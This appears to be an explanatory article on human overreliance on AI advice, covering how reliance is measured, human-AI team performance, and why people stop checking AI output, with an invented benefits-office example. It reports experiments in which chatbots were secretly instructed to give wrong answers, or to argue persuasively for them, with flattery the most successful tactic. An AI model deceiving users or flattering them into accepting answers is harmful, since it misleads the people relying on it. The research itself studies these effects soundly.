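# Overreliance on AI advisers and the loss of clear human decisions

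## AI advice, trust and reliance

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI system's advice when it is wrong, or letting the system make a decision that a person ought to make. Researchers study it in psychology, computer science and human factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines. The subject grew out of research on autopilots and control rooms, and it now concerns any court, clinic or public office where software proposes an answer and a person takes responsibility for it.

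Suppose a benefits officer opens a claim for housing support. Before she reaches the file, she sees a risk score of 82 out of 100 and a recommendation to suspend payment and investigate. The file contains payslips, a tenancy agreement and a letter from the claimant explaining why her income changed in March. Under the agency's rules, the officer decides whether to pay, suspend or ask for more documents, and her name goes on the decision.

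The software in this invented case is an AI adviser, meaning an AI system that recommends, ranks, scores or drafts while a person remains formally responsible for the decision. A chatbot that drafts the officer's refusal letter is also an AI adviser, but a system that suspends payments without an officer's involvement is not.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is the officer's attitude towards the system, the expectation that its advice will be good, and reliance is her behaviour in acting on that advice. The usual source for trust as an attitude is Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which ties it to situations in which the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Other researchers emphasise the risk itself. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a paper on how people choose among AI advisers, treats trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party.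 On either definition, trust and reliance can each occur without the other.

Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of AI Reliance*, illustrate the gap between trust and reliance with COMPAS, a system that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A judge may distrust COMPAS after a bad experience and still base a sentence on its score, because no alternative is available or because using the score lets the judge pass on some of the responsibility. The benefits officer with sixty claims in her queue might also rely on a system she distrusts. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report for a US Air Force laboratory, describes Lee and See's framework as one in which trust combines with self-confidence and other attitudes to form an intention, and workload and task demands then help determine what the person does.

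Researchers disagree about how far overreliance is a matter of trust. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe it as typically unintentional and caused by trust or expectations that do not match the system. That description does not fit the judge who relies on a distrusted score to share the blame, or the officer with sixty claims if she knew the score was unreliable. It seems safer to define overreliance by the act and leave its causes open. An agency therefore cannot find out whether its officers rely on the software well by asking them how much they trust it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of the field's measurements, reach the same conclusion from recent studies.

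### Four outcomes

If someone later establishes whether the claim was genuine, the officer's response to the advice falls into one of four cells. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, uses the same grid and the terms "correct AI reliance" and "correct self-reliance" that appear below.

| | Officer accepts the advice to suspend | Officer rejects the advice to suspend |
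|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** (the claim is false) | Appropriate reliance, in the form of correct AI reliance: the agency stops a false claim | Underreliance: the agency pays a false claim |
| **Advice is wrong** (the claim is genuine) | Overreliance: a genuine claimant loses her payment | Appropriate reliance, in the form of correct self-reliance: the payment continues |

Appropriate reliance therefore requires recognising when the advice is right and when it is wrong, and a high rate of good outcomes does not establish it. Suppose the software is right about 95 claims in every 100 and the officer accepts all 100 recommendations. She gets 95 right. Her correct AI reliance is 100 per cent, but her correct self-reliance is zero, and her review does not help the five people whose claims the software misjudged. Raees and Papangelis argue more generally that a person who follows an accurate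 system in everything is complying with it, which is different from being able to tell good advice from bad.

Researchers hope for complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. In the example, the officer adds nothing to the software's 95 correct recommendations. To improve on them, she would have to catch some of the five errors without overturning too many of the correct recommendations.

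A common explanation for overreliance on AI advice is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence or one's own judgement. The bias is only a disposition, so an officer can have it strongly and still not overrely on a day when all the advice is right, because overreliance means actually following wrong advice.

The grid also hides a difficulty of measurement. When the officer and the software agree, she may have followed the advice, or she may have reached the same view from the payslips. To separate the two, many researchers borrow a procedure from the psychology of advice, the judge-advisor system, in which a person records a first answer, then sees the advice, then gives a final answer. For numerical judgements they calculate the weight of advice:

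weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If the officer first estimates an overpayment of £400, the software puts it at £1,000, and she settles on £850, the weight is 450/600, or 0.75, meaning that she moved three quarters of the way to the software's figure. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 that she adopted it outright. If her first estimate had also been £1,000, the denominator would be zero and the weight would be undefined, which is the problem of coincidence again. The formula also cannot be applied to the officer in the original case, who had no initial estimate because she saw the score before she opened the file.

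The choice of method changes what counts as overreliance. Suppose an officer would have wrongly suspended the payment anyway, and she accepts wrong advice to suspend it. She has overrelied by a simple count of accepted bad advice, but not by the before-and-after definition, which requires a change from a correct answer to an incorrect one. Eckhardt and colleagues regard such differences as major disagreements within the field. Raees and Papangelis, who found only 22 studies that met their criteria among 729 search results, still call the field's measures fragmented. Novices took part in 20 of the 22 studies, which therefore provide rather little evidence about experienced officers.

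A letter drafted by AI can be right in four paragraphs and wrong in the fifth, but Passi and colleagues note that most studies assume an output is wholly right or wholly wrong and that the correct answer is known in advance. Personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer to compare the advice with.

Ibrahim and colleagues report that the common definition of overreliance covers both adopting a wrong output and delegating to a system when delegation is undesirable. The grid leaves out the second kind. If the law entitles a claimant to a decision by a person, an officer who accepts the system's recommendation without reading it has overrelied on the system, even if the recommendation was correct.

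### Forgone decisions and two kinds of opacity

A decision point is a moment at which someone chooses between real alternatives. The housing claim contains several: whether the letter accounts for the change in income, whether to make a telephone call, and whether to stop the payment while the agency investigates. If an officer just reads the score and presses "accept", each of these becomes a forgone decision, which is a choice that was a person's to make but that the person never made.

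Forgone decisions and wrong outcomes can each occur without the other. The officer may study the file for an hour, then wrongly suspend the payment because the score swayed her. She has relied too much on the score, but she has still made a decision. Or she may accept sound advice without reading it. The outcome is then right, but she has made no decision, and checking the agency's error rate will not reveal this.

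A claimant who appeals will want to know how the agency reached its decision. She may be unable to see how the AI arrived at its advice (model opacity), or who made a choice, when or where (decision opacity), or both. These terms are working labels for this discussion, not standard usage.

Most writing on opaque AI concerns the model. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, a philosophical essay on privacy and justification, classifies opacity by who lacks an explanation. If an agency could find out why a claimant scored 82 but does not tell her, the opacity is "shallow". If the analysts do not know either, the system is a black box. Müller reserves "deep" opacity for systems that even the best expert effort could not make clear. He connects opacity to the human practice of giving reasons and argues that explainable AI currently aims to let users of a system explain the decisions they base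 on it.

That aim assumes that they made a decision. If the agency replaced its software with a points list on a single sheet of paper, anyone could work out where the 82 came from. But if the log held only an officer's number and the time 10:42, a tribunal still could not establish whether she weighed the claim, or whether a manager had in effect made the choice months earlier by setting the threshold for suspension at 80. Conversely, an officer who writes down her own finding before she looks at the score, and then notes why she changed that finding, leaves a traceable decision even if nobody can explain the model.

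*Human-controllable AI* (2025), a paper on meaningful human control, makes a related distinction between explainability, which concerns the system's logic, and accountability, which concerns who is responsible. It calls for logs of the input data, the algorithm version and any human intervention in each decision. Such a log would help the tribunal a good deal, although an "accept" entry would not show whether the officer had read the file.

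### From cockpits to chatbots

Concern about overreliance on automation is older than machine learning. From the late 1960s onwards, researchers in aviation and process control described operators who were "out of the loop", meaning they knew too little about the current situation to step in when the automation failed. Lisanne Bainbridge coined the field's best-known phrase, "ironies of automation", in 1983. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* became a standard example in the 1990s, after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew let it drift off course until it ran aground.

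Early authors often did not separate attitude from behaviour. Eckhardt and colleagues quote Christopher Wickens's 1995 definition of a pilot's trust as both believing that the automation will do its job and behaving as if it will. Two years later, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished attitude from use and named the ways use goes wrong. Misuse was overreliance, and disuse was neglect of automation that would have helped. Abuse was when designers or managers automated a function without regard for the effect on human performance. The term places fault with people who are not directly involved in the task, such as the manager with the threshold of 80, who does not handle the claim.

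Psychologists were studying how people take advice from one another, and Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley published their work on the judge-advisor system in 1995. This work became useful to AI research once software began to make predictions as well as act. A warning light on a conveyor belt calls for a set response, but a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, or that a claim is false, may be wrong, and people have to weigh it with other evidence.

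Chatbots widened the problem again. Ibrahim and colleagues point to their fluent, confident prose, their tendency to agree with the user, and their range, from program code to relationship advice, where there is no established correct answer to check against. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, have since proposed the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. Agents, which carry out a series of steps on a user's behalf, widen the problem further. A chatbot shows the user its advice, but an agent may show only the finished work, so the user may never know there were choices to make along the way.

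### The National Academies report

Much of what follows draws on two works from 2021. One is a set of experiments by Han Liu, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan on explanations and unfamiliar cases, and the other is *Human-AI Teaming*, a report from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. *Human-AI Teaming* began with a request from the 711th Human Performance Wing of the Air Force Research Laboratory, which was concerned about the state of the research behind its future systems. In May 2021 the National Academies set up a "fast-track" committee of 11 members, chaired by Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, and gave it nine months. The committee reviewed the literature, held a two-day virtual workshop that July and drew up a list of research priorities. The National Academies released a prepublication copy in 2021 and the finished book is dated 2022,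 so citations to either year refer to the same report.

The committee's remit was military command and control, with a focus on people rather than computer science. The project description excluded human-robot interaction and the teaming of crewed with uncrewed aircraft. The committee treated AI as a highly capable form of automation, so it drew on about 40 years of research into how people handle automatic systems. It held that many of the research needs it identified also applied outside the armed forces, but applying its conclusions to a benefits office remains an inference. Its low opinion of what AI could do in novel situations dates from 2021. Its account of human difficulties has aged better, since the committee expected them to persist with more capable AI. One of these difficulties is that a person reviewing a machine's output can adopt its errors.

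Neither work tested whether overreliance hides the points at which people decide. Governments and companies often answer doubts about AI by keeping a person in charge, which makes users the "last line of defense against AI failures" (Passi and Vorvoreanu, *Overreliance on AI*, 2022). This works only if the person judges the advice. If an agency's officer does not judge the advice on a claim, the agency still has a signature, a time and an outcome that is probably right, but it cannot tell from these whether anyone decided the claim.

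## When following an AI adviser is a mistake

An officer who accepts almost every recommendation may have stopped judging them, or she may simply have a very good adviser. Her acceptance rate alone cannot distinguish the two. Researchers therefore split her decisions by whether the advice was right, and calculate two rates:

overreliance rate = wrong recommendations accepted / all wrong recommendations

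underreliance rate = right recommendations rejected / all right recommendations

Suppose the software advises on 1,000 yes-or-no claims and is right about 900. The officer accepts 95 per cent of the right recommendations and 80 per cent of the wrong ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right advice** | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| **Wrong advice** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Each claim has only two possible answers, so whenever she rejects wrong advice she gets the right one. She gets 855 + 20 = 875 claims right, while the software alone would have got 900. Her overreliance rate is 80 per cent and her underreliance rate is only 5 per cent, yet she rejected 45 correct recommendations and only 20 wrong ones. If she had accepted every recommendation, her overreliance rate would have risen to 100 per cent, but she would have got 25 more claims right. Accepting every recommendation can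 therefore be the most accurate policy even when a person's overreliance rate is already high.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) work out the general relationship in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. Their algebra implies that a reviewer of yes-or-no advice improves on the adviser only if more than half of the advice she rejects is wrong. The officer rejected 65 recommendations, and only 20 of them were wrong. She did better than chance, since 65 random rejections would have left her with about 848 right answers. She was four times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one, but right recommendations were nine times as common, so to break even she needed to be nine times as likely.

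Schoeffer and colleagues also show that some acceptance rates guarantee that a person will do worse than the adviser. If the adviser is right 90 per cent of the time, anyone who accepts less than 80 per cent of its advice must do worse, because she rejects more than 200 recommendations in 1,000 and at most 100 of those can be wrong.

A reviewer's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how she relies on advice. Suppose an adviser is right 70 per cent of the time and the reviewer cannot tell its good advice from its bad. If she accepts half of it, she will be right about half the time. Training that led her to accept only 30 per cent, all of it right, would raise her accuracy to 60 per cent. So would a nudge that led her to accept 90 per cent, even if all her rejections were mistakes. An agency that saw only the improvement could not tell whether its reviewers had become better at judging advice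 or were just accepting more of it.

The two rates also have rivals. Raees and Papangelis found three approaches in the 22 studies they reviewed. Ten studies used rates like those above. Another ten used a pair of measures that require the person to answer before she sees the advice:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice

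relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

These measures leave out the cases in which person and adviser would have agreed anyway. The remaining two studies examined whether the adviser's influence helped or harmed the final decision. The denominator of an "overreliance" figure may therefore differ between experiments.

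### The wrong rate or the wrong cases

The officer made 125 mistakes, 80 of them from accepting wrong advice. By the usual way of counting, overreliance would be her main fault, but she would have done better by accepting all the advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same contradiction in published experiments. People did worse than the AI alone, which suggests they relied on it too little, but most of their losses came from accepting its errors.

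Their solution separates how often a person follows the adviser from how well she chooses when to do so. They look only at cases where her own answer differs from the adviser's, and define her reliance level as the share of those cases where she follows the adviser. They then compare her results with those of an imaginary decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly.

Suppose the officer and the software disagree about 100 claims. In 60 of them the claimant earns a regular wage, and the software is right about 54. In the other 40 the income is irregular, and the software is right about only 16. The officer sides with the software 70 times, without considering the type of income.

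| Way of settling the 100 disagreements | Claims right |
|---|---|
| Always side with the software | 70 |
| Side with the software on regular wages only (the ideal) | 78 |
| Side with the software 70 times, choosing the best 70 | 76 |
| Side with the software 70 times, regardless of income (the officer) | 58 on average |

The ideal decision-maker sides with the software 60 times, so the officer does overrely. Following the software at the wrong rate lowers the score from 78 to 76, which is her reliance loss. The further drop to 58 is her discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong claims. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the ideal score and the score of the better party alone, here 8 claims, so that they can compare experiments. A warning that cut her reliance to the ideal 60 without helping her tell which claims to doubt would lower her score to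 about 54.

Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI of similar ability. The pairs did better than either party alone, but Bansal and colleagues suspected that overreliance had kept the pairs from doing even better. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the shortfall from ideal performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Their main estimate overstates what an ideal decision-maker could achieve, because it assumes one who comes close to knowing the answers, but a more cautious estimate supported the same conclusions.

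The method can also identify experiments in which people had little chance of improving on the AI. Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was consistently better at it. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the human answers, so the participants were not to blame for failing to improve on the AI.

### How people and AI perform together

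*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known meta-analysis of the evidence, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It is now mainly of historical interest, because most of the experiments predate the wide use of chatbots. The paper reports effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

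Whether combining people with AI helped depended mostly on which was better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a paper on the changing role of human judgement, reports a gain of 0.46 where people were better and a loss of 0.54 where the AI was better. MIT Sloan, where the research was done, adds that combinations looked more promising for tasks that involved creating content.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating version by the same team, covers 1,955 results and again finds that people with AI outperform people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results where the experimenters also tested the AI by itself, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35 (confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps the earlier one, so the result is not good evidence that people have become worse at using advice, but it does suggest that generative AI has not removed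 the problem. More than nine in ten of the comparisons had no AI-only condition, so they cannot show whether the person added anything.

Results also varied widely between experiments, so the average is a weak guide to any particular office. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that the 2024 conclusion was too pessimistic because it gave too little attention to human learning. The objection is reasonable if most of the loss is discrimination loss. People can hardly learn which advice to doubt unless they find out which advice was wrong. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) objects instead that comparing average scores with and without AI cannot explain why a combination succeeds.

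### Rejecting good advice

Researchers have long studied underreliance too. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described "algorithm aversion", the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Four years later Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore described "algorithm appreciation", a preference for algorithmic over human judgement. These findings may not conflict, since a person can favour an algorithm at first and drop it after seeing it fail. Recent work has nevertheless concentrated on overreliance. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured overreliance as a separate quantity and only 8 measured underreliance.

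*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports a 2024 experiment by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for physicians without it. The model alone scored 92 per cent. The physicians with access did not get the benefit of what the model could do, but it is unclear from the scores whether they rejected its good answers or never obtained them.

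*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams with 16 AI agents. On one type of question, the human players agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The players' first answer was right 42.8 per cent of the time, and a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4 per cent of the time. The final answer was right 81.7 per cent of the time, higher than the 77.6 per cent a team would have scored by always picking the better of its two AI answers.

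The remaining errors tended towards underreliance. When the players were wrong at first and an AI teammate had the right answer, they failed to use it 3.9 per cent of the time. When they were right at first, the AI misled them 1.7 per cent of the time. In the few cases where one AI repeated the players' wrong answer and the other had the right one, they failed to use the right answer 64.5 per cent of the time, apparently because one AI's agreement was enough to convince them.

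The same players erred in the other direction when they had to delegate. On another type of question, an AI teammate could answer on its own, at the risk of losing points, unless the team muted it beforehand. In hindsight, 73 per cent of the teams' decisions to mute the AI came too late. When teams muted it too early, however, they did so by almost ten questions in a game of twenty.

Whether people rely too much or too little on advice may thus depend on the decision, even within one group on one day. The tournament's conditions also favoured human judgement, because the organisers had chosen questions on which people and machines had different strengths, the players cared about winning, and they had to commit to an answer before seeing any advice. A benefits officer who has sixty claims to decide and sees a score at the top of the screen has none of these advantages.

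### Artificial tasks and missing answers

Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?* that research in this field largely neglects realistic decisions. Raees and Papangelis's review of 22 studies supports them. Participants classified birds, solved mazes and judged hotel reviews. In about 45 per cent of the studies the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise, and in seven the "AI" was simulated. Most studies also measured isolated interactions, whereas an officer uses the same software every day and changes her habits over time.

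The order of events may matter more than any of this. In 20 of the 22 studies, people answered before they saw the advice, a step that Schoeffer and colleagues point out is missing from many real decisions. The standard experiment therefore makes people form their own view, which an overreliant officer doesn't do. It probably understates how much people rely on advice in offices where the advice comes first, though answering first could also make people cling to their initial answer.

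All the measures so far need a known right answer, so they don't work for decisions that have none, such as whether to give a claimant two more weeks to find a document. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have hardly begun to develop measures for generative AI, whose outputs often have no single correct version.

Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose a "reliance certificate" to show how far the support for a recommendation extends. A program tests a language model's choice between two options by repeating the question, then rewording it without changing its meaning, then narrowing it, and finally broadening it or moving it to a related setting. If a model recommends laptops over tablets for college students, the narrower question might concern engineering students and the related one high-school pupils. A recommendation has "no warrant" if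 it changes under repetition or rewording, "conditional" warrant if it changes only when the question is narrowed, "basic" warrant if it changes only when the question is broadened or moved to a related setting, and "strong" warrant if it never changes.

Vardi and Sedoc tested seven models on 100 everyday and professional questions. Independent people tended to agree more on recommendations with stronger warrant. This association was positive for all seven models and statistically significant for six. It also held after they allowed for the models' stated confidence, so the certificate adds information beyond that confidence.

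But stable advice can be wrong. A model with a consistent prejudice could give the same bad recommendation in every version of the question and earn the strongest rating, and people may well agree because they share the prejudice. The certificate is most useful when it detects a reversal, because the reversal identifies a fact on which the choice depends. For example, an officer who learns that the advice would change if the claimant had children knows to check the file for any children.

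### Does better AI make deference correct?

Arithmetic strongly supports deferring to a good adviser. If the software were right about 990 claims in 1,000, an officer who still rejected 5 per cent of its right recommendations would discard about 50 of them, and could catch at most ten errors. To break even, she would have to be 99 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. The pooled experiments also support deference, since human-AI combinations did worse than the AI alone where the AI was the better party. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the case for deference should be stronger wherever its successors have widened their lead over people.

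The argument depends on the adviser being better at the task. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, compared ways of checking whether published social science could be reproduced. Teams assisted by AI did better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams without AI. Putting the AI in charge of that job would have been a mistake, at least with the models those teams used.

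Software that is very accurate on average can also be unreliable for one type of claim. Suppose it makes ten errors in 1,000 claims, all among the 16 from seasonal workers. An officer who follows it on the other 984 and decides those 16 herself will beat the software if she gets at least seven of them right, since it gets only six. She doesn't need to be more accurate than the software overall, but she does need to know where it is weak. An agency could find this out for her by breaking down the software's error rate by type of claim.

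A less accurate judge can still improve a decision. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of either kind alone, because people and AI systems made different errors. This is evidence against ignoring human judgement, but it is weaker evidence for the usual arrangement, in which one person reviews one recommendation, because that person may adopt the adviser's errors instead of judging independently.

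So the argument for deference is sound within limits. If the software is more accurate than officers on a known type of claim, and officers cannot tell which of its recommendations are wrong, their case-by-case review will make the results less accurate. An agency in this position has little reason to demand that officers reject more recommendations.

Accuracy, however, treats all errors as equal. If every recommendation in the first example was to suspend a payment, then by rejecting advice the officer let 45 false claims through and saved 20 genuine claimants from losing their income. If the agency considers it more than 2.25 times as bad to cut off a genuine claimant as to pay a false claim, her 875 right answers are better than the software's 900. The measure of Guo and colleagues can take this into account because it scores decisions by their payoff, but someone still has to decide how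 bad each kind of error is, and they can't work that out from the software's accuracy. An agency that reports only the number of right answers is in effect treating both kinds of error as equally bad.

An overall accuracy score also doesn't show who bears the errors. It is the same 90 per cent whether a hundred mistakes are spread across all claimants or concentrated in one neighbourhood. People also contribute things to a decision that accuracy scores don't measure. Anita Williams Woolley, who studies organisations at Carnegie Mellon University, lists context, judgement and accountability among them. A claimant's legal right to a decision by a person doesn't depend on how accurate the software is either.

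An agency can still choose to follow its software on a particular type of claim after testing it on those claims and weighing the errors. If the agency decides this openly, someone has made a choice and can defend it.

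## Why people accept AI advice without checking it

An officer can also come to follow her software without anyone deciding that she should. In her first week she might compare every recommendation with the payslips and phone an employer when something looks odd. Few of these checks turn up a mistake, each takes several minutes, and the software's summaries read well. She may have a sensible reason each time she checks less, but by the third month she just glances at the score and accepts it.

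### When a check pays

A check on a piece of advice pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that the check catches the error, L is the loss the error would cause, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose a wrong suspension does £1,000 of harm, a check takes £20 of the officer's time, and her checks catch half of all errors. Checking then pays only if p × 0.5 × 1,000 is more than 20, which means that p must be above 0.04. Once she believes that fewer than four recommendations in 100 are wrong, she has a reason to stop.

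But her p is usually an average. Suppose that 950 of her next 1,000 claims are routine and the software gets 2 per cent of them wrong, while the other 50 are unusual and it gets 30 per cent of them wrong. That makes 34 errors, or 3.4 per cent, which is below her threshold.

| Claims she checks | Cost of checking | Loss prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| All 1,000 | £20,000 | £17,000 | −£3,000 |
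| Only the 50 unusual ones | £1,000 | £7,500 | £6,500 |

She is right that checking every claim costs more than it saves. But she has also stopped checking unusual claims, where each check costs £20 and prevents an average of £150 of harm. To do better, she would have to recognise an unusual claim before deciding whether to check it, and she can't tell from a risk score of 82 whether a claim is unusual.

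Changes in the other terms can also discourage checking. If the officer counts only the £200 of trouble an error would cause her, and leaves out the claimant's loss, the threshold rises from 0.04 to 0.2. It also rises to 0.2 if she understands seasonal work so poorly that she would catch only one error in ten. If a long queue triples the cost of her time, the threshold rises to 0.12.

The rule is a simplification, but closely related ideas appear in published work. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit of getting it right. They ran five studies in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. People accepted more of its wrong answers when the mazes were larger,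 and fewer when a right answer earned them more money. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025), an economic model of the market for AI agents, has the same four elements, except that users choose how hard to check and each extra bit of effort is more burdensome than the last.

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, a quarter of the participants said they check a chatbot's answers depending on the possible consequences of an error. Others check only when an answer looks wrong or strange. People who do this will miss plausible errors, and they need to know enough about the subject to recognize a strange answer.

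### How the expected error rate falls

An officer estimates p partly from her own checks, which make the software look more accurate than it is. If they catch half of all errors, software that is wrong 6 per cent of the time will seem to be wrong 3 per cent of the time, because every error she misses looks like a correct recommendation. She will stop checking, although each £20 check was preventing £30 of harm. After that she finds no errors, and she has no reason to raise her estimate unless she hears of successful appeals.

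People may accept an AI's advice without checking it even when its earlier advice was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then had a chatbot argue for a particular answer to five of them. In the first of their four experiments, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, a chatbot that had been right all four times before persuaded 95 per cent of the students who disagreed with it, while one that had been wrong all four times persuaded 61 per cent.

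Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no reliable difference to how often people accepted its answers. They accepted the answer of a consistently wrong chatbot 48 per cent of the time, and of a consistently right one 38 per cent of the time. Across the experiments, reliance tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of errors. Jones and colleagues had instructed the chatbot to be as persuasive as it could, so the percentages probably overstate how often people would accept an ordinary adviser's answers. Still, the results suggest that many people begin with a low estimate of p and keep it because they see no evidence against it.

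People may also base their estimate of an assistant's accuracy on a different task. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use one simulated assistant for three jobs. It was right 30 per cent of the time about grammar, 60 per cent about travel plans and 90 per cent about pictures. For every ten points more faith people had in the assistant at the end of one job, they began the next with three or four points more, although its accuracy at one job did not predict its accuracy at the next. They then revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, would require. They saw the correct answer after every trial, which few officers do. An officer who has watched the software handle regular wages well may therefore expect too much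 of it when the first seasonal worker's claim arrives, and take a long time to notice the mistake.

In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Steven Shaw describes chatbot users who see an AI do well at a structured task such as programming, then start using it for questions about mental health or for writing a book. They don't know that its accuracy on those tasks is very different.

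Fluent, confident answers also make people think an error is less likely, without supplying any evidence of accuracy. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the fifth question was one the student had felt especially unsure about. After conversations with a chatbot averaging little more than a minute, students' mean confidence on that question rose from 21 to 76 per cent, while their accuracy went from 51 to 47 per cent. In a later experiment, conversations persuaded people far more often than bare statements of the answer did, and flattery was the chatbot tactic most closely associated with success.

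An AI's answer can also be fluent but incomplete. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports an event-planning experiment in which the AI's output left out some information. Participants seldom checked the output, apparently because they did not realise that anything was missing.

Checking may not always decline as trust grows. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) notes that no study it reviewed had directly tested this in everyday chatbot use, where a person can look up a fact or ask the question again within seconds. When checking is that quick, it could become a routine that people follow whatever they think of the system, much as an officer might telephone every employer because her agency's procedure requires it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, likewise notes that links to sources make checking easier.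 It also reports that a general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how people responded to diagnostic advice. The rule would predict roughly this result, since such a warning doesn't identify which answer to doubt.

### Shaw and Nave's experiments

Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave add System 3, which is reasoning done outside the brain by an AI. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for when a person stops thinking about a problem and leaves it to the AI. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which the person hands over a specific piece of work, as with a calculator, but keeps thinking about the problem.

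They tested the idea in three experiments with 1,372 people in total, counting a small online repeat of the first. Everyone received seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer that takes a few seconds to check. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10p, but then the bat would cost £1.10 and the total would be £1.20. The correct answer is 5p.

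Most participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random and about equally often, with a short explanation either way.

In Study 1, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory, 121 of them without a chatbot. The rest had one and consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to be right and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong.

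Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3 to 77.0 on a scale of 100. Confidence did not fall significantly among those who received more wrong answers from it. Wharton Executive Education (2026), the business school's own account of the research, suggests that AI suppresses the feeling that something is wrong, which would normally lead a person to think again. This is an interpretation, because the experiment measured confidence but not that feeling.

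The 79.8 per cent figure counts all accepted bad advice, so it probably includes mistakes people would have made without the chatbot. The chatbot's wrong answers were the tempting ones, and people without it got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is better evidence of harm. If anything, it understates the effect on people who asked the chatbot, because it includes puzzles on which people did not use it.

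### Time pressure, temperament and money

In Study 2, Shaw and Nave gave 228 people 30 seconds for each puzzle and another 257 as long as they liked. Everyone could use the chatbot on every puzzle except one, which served as a baseline. Study 3 recruited 450 people online. Some earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right.

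| Puzzles solved (per cent) | Without chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no time limit | 46.9 | 80.0 | 20.4 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 32.6 | 71.3 | 12.1 |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

The chatbot columns for Study 2 cover only people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, while those for Study 3 cover everyone, including people who ignored it.

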